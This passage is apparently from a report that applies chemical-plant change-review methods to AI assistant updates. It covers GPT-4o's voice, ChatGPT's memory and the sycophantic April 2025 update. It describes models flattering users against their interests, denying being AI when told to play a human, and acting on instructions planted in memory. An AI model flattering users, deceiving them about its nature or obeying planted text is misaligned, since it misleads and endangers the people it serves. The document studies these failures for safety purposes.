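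This forecast is about as good as a hazard review could produce. But OpenAI set no measure of reliance, no threshold for action and no date for finishing the work. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to track a hazard to close-out the way plant staff would track a job left until after start-up.

OpenAI did follow up, and by March 2025 it had completed a randomized trial with the MIT Media Lab and a study of people already using the voice feature.

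### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging, more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as uncontrolled use.

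They detected no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. The paper's first version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), reported that voice had advantages over text that faded with heavy use, but the revised analysis replaces that result.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever group they were in. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, because Fang and colleagues did not assign the amount of use, and people who were already becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more.

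The lack of a significant effect is evidence only against effects large enough for the trial to detect. If the groups were roughly equal in size, about 327 people used each mode. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. The detectable difference would be somewhat smaller if the analysis adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. A large average difference between voice and text over four weeks is therefore unlikely, but the trial could have missed a small one.

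A severe effect on a few people would be even harder to detect. If voice made one user in a hundred lonelier by one standard deviation, average loneliness would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, about a twentieth of the smallest effect the trial could detect.

The companion study gives some evidence that any harm would be concentrated in this way. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) describes automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, surveys of over 4,000 users, and three months of usage data from about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. According to The Decoder, emotional bonds developed mainly in a small group of heavy voice users. Reviewers can use this finding to decide whom to watch, but it cannot separate the effect of the feature from the needs of the people it attracts, because these users chose voice themselves.

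The choice of outcome also matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same 981 people would rather discuss personal matters with an AI or a human. Over the month, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations had been personal. This is close to the substitution OpenAI had predicted, though the trial's main outcomes had shown no effect of conversation type. The shift in preference could precede a change in how people live, but it does not show that one has happened.

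The trial could not show whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Later trials have included people who did not use one. In a study by the research network CESifo, half of 12,365 French adults typed personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. A smaller trial of 296 students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), lasted two weeks. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, and using the chatbot helped no more than keeping a journal.

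Both trials used text only, so they do not test whether voice adds to the effect. They do suggest that part of the hazard may come from chatbot companionship in general. A review limited to what is new about voice would set that part aside as an existing risk.

### Hazards missing from the list

OpenAI trained GPT-4o so that its behaviour would be "invariant across different user voices", and tested whether its safety behaviour was consistent across voices. This consistency is right for accents but wrong when a nine-year-old asks how to make a firework, because the safe answer depends on who is asking.

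Later studies measured this problem directly. *VoxSafeBench* found much larger failures when the danger lay in the speaker or the surroundings than when it lay in the words. Models often answered as usual because they did not detect the cue, did not act on it or could not identify a suitable response. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave unsafe or otherwise failed responses to about 70% of 290 test questions asked in either of two synthetic child voices. A small open model may do worse than the best commercial assistants, and some of its answers may have been unsafe for adults too.

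Training seems able to reduce this fault. *ParaBridge* (2026) gives examples in which an ordinary speech model gave a child practical guidance for dangerous activities, while a version trained to use vocal cues suggested a supervised or age-appropriate alternative. But this remedy conflicts with a privacy control. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a voice, and a model must infer that the speaker is a child before it can adapt its answer. Somebody has to decide which conclusions the model may act on, and separate reviews of privacy and child safety could each miss the conflict.

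OpenAI described its list as illustrative, and its red teamers included specialists in child safety. They may have raised the problem without OpenAI publishing it.

Another omission is how the assistant answers when someone asks whether it is human. Gausen and colleagues asked several systems this question in 42,000 voice tests and 7,000 text tests. The systems often admitted to being AI under ordinary instructions, but did so much less often when told to play a human role. Ordering them never to admit to being AI could nearly eliminate the admissions. The results also varied between developers and between voice and text.

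OpenAI's list focused on the ChatGPT app, whose users already know they are talking to an AI. The hazard becomes serious when a business puts a similar model on a telephone line, where callers may have only the voice to judge whether they are talking to a machine. A developer that had reviewed voice for its own app would need another review before offering it to other companies, even if the model had not changed.

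### The "Sky" voice

OpenAI had already had trouble with one of its own approved voices. It introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and within days the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that ChatGPT's Sky voice sounded like hers. She had played an AI companion in the 2013 film "Her". She hired lawyers, who asked OpenAI how it had made the voice. According to Fortune (2024), she said the company then "reluctantly" agreed to take it down.

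OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's side. Casting directors received more than 400 submissions in May 2023 and narrowed them to 14 actors, from whom an OpenAI team chose five. The actors recorded in June and July. On 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Scarlett Johansson to become a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. The five voices, including Sky, went live on 25 September. Altman approached Johansson again on 10 May 2024, three days before the announcement of GPT-4o, and OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May. The company maintains that Sky's voice is the natural voice of a different actress. According to TechRadar's *The ChatGPT ‘Sky’ assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson’s voice*, documents that OpenAI showed to the Washington Post suggest that the company hired this actress months before Altman contacted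 Johansson.

A strict safety review would probably not have included the dispute, because OSHA's rule covers safety and health, and nobody was in physical danger. The classifier against voice imitation would not have helped either, because it compares the model's speech with the approved voices, and Sky was one of them. Reviewers of GPT-4o could also have regarded Sky as settled, since it had been in ChatGPT for nearly eight months.

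A wider review could have covered this risk with little effort by asking whether listeners might mistake the voice for a particular person's. OpenAI could have played unlabelled recordings to a few hundred people and asked who the voice reminded them of. Its stated principle that AI voices should not "deliberately mimic" a celebrity concerns the company's intentions, but the risk to Johansson depended on what listeners heard. Reviewers would have had an obvious reason to run the test if they knew she had turned the company down; otherwise, they would have had to notice the resemblance themselves.

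## Memory and harms that develop slowly

An assistant's memory can change with each conversation and affect later ones, whereas its voice stays the same after launch until the company changes it. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4o review that remembered details might make users more dependent. That dependence would take time to develop, as would some other harms that memory could cause.

### How an assistant remembers

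A language model's weights do not change during a conversation, and a new conversation can draw on earlier ones only if other software supplies notes from them. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) divides this software's work into three steps. Extraction turns a conversation into short notes, such as "The user is vegetarian". Retrieval selects notes for a new conversation. Formatting inserts them into the text the model receives before it answers.

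Some products retrieve only the notes that resemble the user's question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts extracted from the large assistants, which suggest that these products usually add a fixed set of notes to every conversation instead. The model may therefore receive a note about the user's divorce along with a request for a soup recipe.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes several methods that ChatGPT has used to remember information about users. "Saved memories" are separate items that ChatGPT saved at the user's request or on its own. "Reference chat history" draws on details from past conversations, and these details can change as the software updates what it keeps. The newest version runs in the background, reads across many conversations and keeps a summary of the user up to date. On some plans, memory can also use the user's files and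 connected apps such as Gmail.

ChatGPT's memory summary may leave things out, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Deleting a conversation does not delete memories saved from it. If a user deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT may draw on the original conversation again. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to a fact but does not delete the source. To remove a fact completely, the user has to find and delete it in the summary, saved memories, current and archived conversations, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

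The dates below come from OpenAI's own posts and from the company announcements that Pulipaka and colleagues cite.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | OpenAI | Starts testing saved memories with a small share of users |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | Launches saved memories |
| 5 September 2024 | OpenAI | Makes them available to free users |
| November 2024 | Google | Adds memory to Gemini |
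| 10 April 2025 | OpenAI | Lets ChatGPT draw on all past conversations, for Plus and Pro subscribers first |
| 3 June 2025 | OpenAI | Gives free users a lighter version that uses recent conversations |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Adds memory to Claude for teams at work |
| 4 June 2026 | OpenAI | Introduces the background summary, for American subscribers first |

Some AI assistants use data from other services. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Meta AI app tailors its replies using people's activity on Facebook and Instagram, and that Gemini can use their web searches.

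The April 2025 change probably mattered most, because it covered conversations people had already had. OpenAI said in an update to *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that the function would stay off by default for anyone who had opted out of memory, which implies that it was on for other subscribers.

### A review of the April 2025 change

Suppose a company follows MOC when it wants to make the same change to an assistant with saved memories. The originator's request gives the purpose (users will repeat themselves less), the technical basis (tests of how accurate the extracted notes are) and the duration (permanent). The change is not a replacement in kind, since it alters the text the model receives. It also affects privacy, security and vulnerable users, so the company asks for a HAZOP rather than a checklist.

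The team starts with the design intent of each stage. The software should save true and useful details, keep them current, retrieve the relevant ones and delete every copy when the user asks. The team then applies the guide words, including "part of" for something incomplete and "as well as" for something extra.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
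| Writing, "more": saves a health problem that the user mentioned in passing | The software chooses what to save | The detail appears in a later reply, perhaps in front of a colleague | An instruction not to save sensitive details unless asked | Count how often it saves them in test conversations |
| Writing, "part of": saves the user's claim without the assistant's correction | Notes record mainly what the user said | A false belief shapes later advice | None, because the user thinks the note is right | Save the correction too, and test later answers |
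| Writing, "other than": saves something untrue | It takes a joke or a friend's problem for a fact about the user | Wrong advice with no obvious source | The user can read and edit notes | Link each note to the message it came from |
| Writing, "as well as": saves instructions that someone planted in a document | It treats outside text like the user's own words | A stranger influences later conversations | A notice that memory has changed | Label the source of each note, and ask before saving outside text |
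| Storing, "late": keeps a fact that is out of date | Notes have no expiry date | Advice based on an old address or medicine | The user can edit notes | Date each note and recheck old ones |
| Retrieving, "other than": brings up a fact from another part of the user's life | Every conversation receives all the notes | Embarrassing or distorted replies | Temporary chats without memory | Select notes by topic, and count the useful ones this loses |
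| Retrieving, "no": leaves out an allergy | The selection is too strict | Dangerous advice to someone who assumes the assistant knows | General safety training | Test notes that matter for safety separately |
| Deleting, "part of": removes one copy of a fact and keeps another | Conversations, notes and files hold separate copies | A fact that the user thought was gone comes back | A help page that lists the steps | Offer one control for all copies |

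Users are unlikely to notice a missing correction, a planted instruction or a leftover copy, so the team must complete the actions that address these three problems before launch. In the pre-startup safety review, someone uses a test account to tell the assistant a fact, deletes it and then asks the assistant for it. The company also has to tell users that the assistant now uses old conversations. Close-out covers the remaining actions, each with an owner and a due date.

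Anyone who fills in this table today has hindsight, so the table does not prove that a team in early 2025 would have written the same rows. OpenAI did foresee some of the risks. In February 2024 it promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. But its current help page warns that sensitive information "can appear in Memory if you share it".

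### Corrections that go missing

The best evidence is for the harm that arises when memory saves a user's mistaken claim without its correction. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view and the assistant discussed it. They then gave a model either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory product had extracted from it, and asked a related question. Among the questions that the model answered correctly with no context, they counted how often it switched to the user's mistake.

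On 200 moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation. With notes from three products, the rate rose to 41.2% (Mem0), 34.3% (MemOS) and 18.1% (Zep). On science and medicine, it rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. A model may treat a stored moral view as a preference to respect, which could explain part of the difference.

The products' notes tended to keep the user's opinion but omit the assistant's objection. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes, about 47 tokens (word fragments) in total. Mem0's results were almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but the rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. Extracting notes from the assistant's side of the conversation as well, or summarizing the history, reduced the problem.

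A team that applied the guide word "part of" to the writing stage could have found this fault before launch and fixed it with little effort. But the experiment covered products that developers add to a model, and the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may behave differently.

### How much memory raises sycophancy

Jain and colleagues collected real conversations by asking 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten accounts of personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the writer was at fault.

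When the models also received a memory profile summarizing a student's conversations, sycophancy rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with profiles, although Llama became more sycophantic with the full conversations. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student. If so, an engineer could make an assistant more sycophantic by rewording one instruction, without changing any stored notes.

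A larger study by Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller average effect. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the users were invented and the questions deliberately difficult, these figures measure how sensitive the models are to user profiles, not how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

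Personalization can increase one kind of deference and reduce another, which a single score for sycophancy would hide. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that most of nine models gave more emotional validation when they had personal information, but that when users asked for open-ended advice, the personalized replies were less likely to accept their framing of the problem.

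Memory can make a model more sycophantic, and OpenAI has acknowledged that this happens in some cases. But the effect varies too much for a company to rely on tests of someone else's model. The company also has to repeat its own tests with memory switched on whenever it replaces the model, even if the memory software hasn't changed.

Test results also depend on how testers supply the notes. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT and Gemini had preferences for insecure programming habits stored in memory. The share of code with vulnerabilities rose by 11.0 to 15.3 percentage points, with no matching rise in warnings. When the testers typed the same preferences as an ordinary message, the increase was 7.0 to 8.3 points and warnings were much more common. A company that tests memory by pasting notes into the chat, which is easier than filling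 a real memory, could therefore underestimate the danger.

### Facts that are misplaced, false or planted

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models bring up facts in the wrong context. They gave 18 models sets of stored notes, each followed by a question, and asked for three replies to each question. A model failed a question if any reply misused a note. The median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant facts and about 98% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 did best, with failure rates of 4% and 59%. These rates do not measure how often users meet the problem, because the researchers had searched for combinations that made models fail. However, they consider their sycophancy questions close to realistic use.

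They also tried the action in the table, passing on only the notes that closely matched the question. A strict filter cut failures with irrelevant facts from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models failed to make full use of helpful notes on 97% of questions, up from 20%. This would make the missing allergy more likely, so the team could not settle the two retrieval rows separately.

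Sorting notes by topic can create false memories too. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that begins "She began weekly therapy sessions". "She" is the user's girlfriend, introduced in an earlier note. If the software files the two notes separately, the model may be unable to identify who is in therapy.

Summaries can combine true facts into a false one. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had processed two emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a colleague £25,000. It summarized these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, it replied "£20,000", which nobody had offered.

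ChatGPT itself had a problem with out-of-date notes. In *Dreaming*, its post on the 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI says that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* adds that old memories could contradict one another. The redesigned system updates memories automatically, so a planned trip is recorded as a past one after its date has passed.

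OpenAI's post lists three aims that it tests memory against: carrying useful facts forward, following preferences and staying current. The list does not include resisting a user's false belief or keeping a fact out of the wrong conversation. OpenAI may test for these without publishing the results, but a company that measured only the three aims could improve all of its scores while making the assistant more sycophantic.

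Planted instructions are a security problem because they come from someone other than the user. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites research in which malicious content entered memory through ordinary interactions and could influence later sessions. It recommends labelling each note with its origin, keeping sensitive notes separate, and checking doubtful notes before they affect an important action. The table also includes labelling notes by origin.

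I found no documented case of ChatGPT failing to delete something after a user had followed every step. Deletion is more likely to fail because the user stops after the first step.

### Lawsuits that name memory

Several lawsuits against OpenAI allege that memory was a cause of harm. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced seven California suits that it had filed jointly with another group. The suits list persistent memory among the features that OpenAI allegedly used to increase engagement.

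In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose a year earlier, sued OpenAI over drug advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave him. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*, the complaint lists memory first among five allegedly dangerous design features. It alleges that memory was on by default and had stored that he had a "severe" substance use disorder. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes a further allegation that the model made "personalized suggestions" about drugs. OpenAI expressed sympathy in a statement.

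If the allegations are true, the table above has a gap. It covers an assistant that fails to retrieve a fact that matters for safety, but not one that has the fact and gives dangerous advice anyway. The team might have identified this failure by applying the guide word "reverse" and asking whether a note that should make the assistant more careful could make it less careful.

The third case concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), her mother's lawyers say that ChatGPT responded appropriately when she mentioned suicidal thoughts in 2024, then became more intimate and less protective after a series of updates. They allege that "enhanced memory features" contributed to this by creating the impression of a caring companion who knew her.

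OpenAI was also changing the model during those months, so the sequence of events cannot show how much memory contributed. An expert could test this by replaying the same messages to the same version of the model, with and without the stored notes, but only if OpenAI had kept both that version and the notes.

### A change without a release

Memory is a hard case for MOC because the procedure starts when somebody proposes a change. A company launches memory once, but each user's assistant then keeps changing as notes build up, without anyone filing a change request. As a result, two people with the same version can get different advice.

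Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant in a doctor's office that stores notes about one patient's diabetes and her family's heart disease. Months later, a second diabetic patient asks about medicines, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Each note is accurate and has a proper use. A HAZOP that looks at one note at a time would probably miss this danger because it comes from the notes as a collection.

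To measure the effect, the researchers ran simulated office work through eight memory designs and saved a copy of each memory after every 200 interactions. They tested the same 40 requests with each copy and with no memory, then counted the unsafe replies that appeared only with memory and that they could trace to a stored note. In designs that searched widely and kept notes for a long time, the rate of these replies tended to rise as the memory filled, reaching roughly 30% to 50%. In a design that favoured recent notes, it stayed at about 10% to 20%. The researchers had chosen requests that were likely to cause trouble, but a random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

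Their first attempt shows why a company cannot simply count problems over time. They gave an assistant the emails of an employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated over the months, but they also did so for an assistant with no memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the collapse approached.

Slow drift also happens in chemical plants, where safety specialists call it creeping change. Gyenes's *Learning from creeping changes* defines it as a build-up of minor changes that people ignore or accept as normal until they amount to a big change and lead to a major accident. The Chemical Engineer's *A new hazard identification methodology can identify creeping changes* suggests that creeping change may partly explain the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft with 14 people on board.

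The closest parallel to memory is an explosion that killed four people at the Pembroke refinery in Wales in 2011. AIChE's *Effects from Changes May Take Years to Appear* (2023) traces it to a change more than ten years earlier, when the refinery rerouted a waste stream into a storage tank to recover a chemical called amine. The stream also contained flammable liquid, which collected on top of the amine. Some operators knew this and occasionally drained it off, but the refinery had not documented the practice. When workers came to clean the tank, their permit did not mention flammable liquid, and a spark, probably from static electricity, ignited the vapour.

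Although the danger at Pembroke built up slowly, it began with a single decision that an MOC review could have examined. Reviewers would have had to ask what the tank would contain after years of use, and who would check. Reviewers of a memory launch can ask the same about the assistant's notes. They could fill test accounts with a year of simulated conversations and ask the assistant the same questions at each stage, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. This would take much less than a year and would show some of the drift before any user experienced it.

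A defender of the plant model can also point out that MOC was meant to work alongside other reviews. A plant updates its process hazard analysis every five years, whether or not anyone has proposed a change, and the Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) offers a method for finding gradual changes. I think this answers the objection well, but a company that copied only the MOC paragraph of the American rule would leave out the regular update, which is the part it needs most for memory. It would also need updates far more often than every five years, since ChatGPT's memory had three main designs between April 2024 and June 2026.

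MOC does contribute one useful idea, the time limit on temporary changes. A stored note is a small change to one person's assistant. The company could let notes about a crisis, an illness or a strong belief expire after a fixed period unless the user confirms them.

Software can also check notes when the assistant retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts from the retrieved notes whether the reply will be unsafe. It caught 97% to 98% of the unsafe cases, although its other scores imply that about half of its alarms were false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the assistant answer without its notes.

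These checks all test for changes in the assistant, but the user may be changing too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots and finds signs that the people and chatbots reinforced each other's false beliefs. The people influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. Memory could carry that last influence into new conversations, but the study did not measure whether it does.

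A simulated user cannot become deluded or lonely, and a real user might not become so within a trial of a few weeks. To find out whether memory makes users deluded or lonely, a company would have to turn it on for some randomly chosen volunteers, leave it off for the rest, and follow both groups for many months.

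## Personality, personas and the power to stop a launch

Memory may take months to harm a user, but users noticed the fault in ChatGPT's new personality within days of its release in April 2025. Some of OpenAI's own testers had sensed it before the launch, which went ahead anyway. The episode therefore tests the fourth premise, that a reviewer's finding would bind whoever controls the launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

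OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning to steer it towards replies that score well on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's personality.

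The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

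As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose an honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user ratings. User ratings start with 20% of the total weight, and two changes each add 12 percentage points.

| Changes made | Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
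| Either one | 32% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Both | 44% | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An engineer who tested either change alone would find that training still favoured honesty. With both, it favours flattery.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results with the old one. Those users seemed to like it. But no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

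The A/B test also had a weakness that OpenAI's account does not mention. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A good result was therefore likely whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk to the new version and judge how it behaves. Some of them said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update and has since called this the wrong decision.

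| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Late at night, OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version, and paying users are due to get it later that day |
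| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Editing the prompt could only partly fix the sycophancy. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out in a comment reported by The Decoder (2025) that sycophancy learned in training is in the model's weights, so instructions cannot simply switch it off.

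### What reporters and lawyers have added

The fullest outside account comes from the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers produced many candidates for the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

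A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both could be true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves but wrote milder formal feedback. The difference matters because a company can more easily excuse overruling an impression than overruling a named hazard.

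The reporters also found that GG, the late-March version OpenAI went back to, was not safe. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just described as too sycophantic. But GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. OpenAI did not want to lose those gains, and hundreds of millions of people went on using GG.

Lawsuits over ChatGPT often cite the sycophancy of GPT-4o, but some of the events they describe came before the April update. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, contend that the model's sycophancy and humanlike manner led to his suicide, according to Fortune (2025). He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update. In the case of Alice Carrier, who died that July, lawyers from Tech Justice Law allege that an update "dialed up" the sycophancy. Their example of the new tone is a reply telling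 her that her girlfriend's angry mother was in the wrong, but it dates from 21 April, three days before the rollout began. If these allegations are right, the problem was already present in GG, the version before the update, or in earlier ones, and stopping the update, HH, would not have removed it.

Other court papers concern how OpenAI approves launches. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved many features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that directors who asked for proof learned that some had not been approved. It also alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing for the original GPT-4o from months to one week in 2024 to launch before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint takes much of this from press reports, and neither allegation is about April 2025.

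These are claims by one side. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a California judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, and by 1 December there were 33. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter law on defective products. If the cases go further, the families' lawyers may obtain the most important document here, the record of who approved HH and what they had read.

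### The update against the plant procedure

OpenAI already had something like most of the steps in MOC.

| Step in a plant | OpenAI in April 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the change | Put the update through its launch process, although it expected the effect to be subtle | Existed |
| Explain why it should work | Tested the ingredients separately, then the whole model | Existed, but user ratings helped both to train the model and to judge it |
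| Look for hazards | Ran safety tests, mostly for misuse by malicious people, with some on suicide and health | Missing for sycophancy |
| Have competent people inspect it | Asked experienced designers to talk to the model | Worked, but did not bind |
| Authorize it | Weighed the testers' doubts against the scores | Existed, with no published rule for settling a conflict |
| Inform the people affected | Made no announcement in advance and published thin release notes | Mostly missing |
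| Check it after start-up | Found the fault in two days and withdrew the update | Worked, but restored a version with a milder form of the fault |

The change triggered a review here, unlike in the Grok incidents, where a change bypassed it. The missing hazard test is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had instructed the assistant not to be sycophantic in its *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how its models should behave, as Fortune noted at the time. In plant terms, the company did not check the finished equipment against its written specification. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

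In a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was following the results of automated tests and A/B tests instead of the judgment of the people who had talked to the model.

### Who can say no in a plant

Plants normally keep reviewers independent of the person who proposed a change because the proposer usually has a deadline or has already told other people that the change will work.

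Riskier changes should get a more formal review, just as they need a more senior approver. AIChE advises that a site with a sound safety culture can rely more on the judgement of trained staff, while one with an uncertain culture may need stricter rules and closer supervision. A site that makes many changes may also need more detailed procedures and more people to carry them out. Under this advice, a company that keeps updating an assistant for 500 million people would need a strict review process.

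A formally independent reviewer may not act independently when a plant is in a hurry. Stopping a job causes a delay that everyone notices the same day, but any accident it prevents goes unseen. A reviewer who stops several jobs that would probably have been harmless also gets a reputation for being difficult. At Williams Geismar, managers approved the new valves after the unit was already running with them.

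The Texas City explosion of 2005 is a worse case. The Chemical Safety Board's final report (2007) found that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior managers had weakened safety at the refinery. The 15 people who died were in or near contractors' office trailers beside a hazardous unit. The refinery had started an MOC review for siting the trailer where most of them were, but the contractors moved in before it was finished.

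OpenAI had a similar incentive to launch, since HH brought people back more often. Model Behavior was a separate team with its own expertise, which gave it some independence, but its opinion was only advisory. Neither OpenAI nor the New York Times has identified who made the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person was also responsible for ChatGPT's growth.

### Would a veto have stopped the update?

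The main evidence that MOC would have helped is the employees' account. If the Model Behavior team had noticed excessive validation and was calling it sycophancy, it had a specific objection based on a published rule. Under MOC, the update could not have gone out until someone answered it. The user ratings would have been a poor answer, because people who enjoy flattery rate it highly. A reviewer who had to write down why the ratings outweighed the objection might well have noticed this.

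A veto would also have caused users little inconvenience. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if the testers had objected to all five and delayed each by a week, users would have waited a total of five weeks for improvements that most of them were not expecting.

OpenAI's account makes a veto look much less useful. The testers felt that something was off, but the model had passed its tests and users liked it. Most people in that position would approve the launch. To block it, they would have had to tell colleagues who had worked on the update for weeks that it should wait because of its tone, without being able to say what harm the tone would do. Plant reviewers have signed off on changes when they had far better grounds to object, as they did at Williams when the form asked about sealing the valves.

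GG supports this more pessimistic reading. It had presumably been through the same process a month earlier, and it reached everyone. We don't know whether the testers objected to it, but either they missed the problem or their objections failed to stop that launch too. When OpenAI returned to GG in late April, it could no longer claim not to know about the hazard, which had been named and reported in the newspapers. The company still accepted some of that hazard in exchange for better mathematics and coding.

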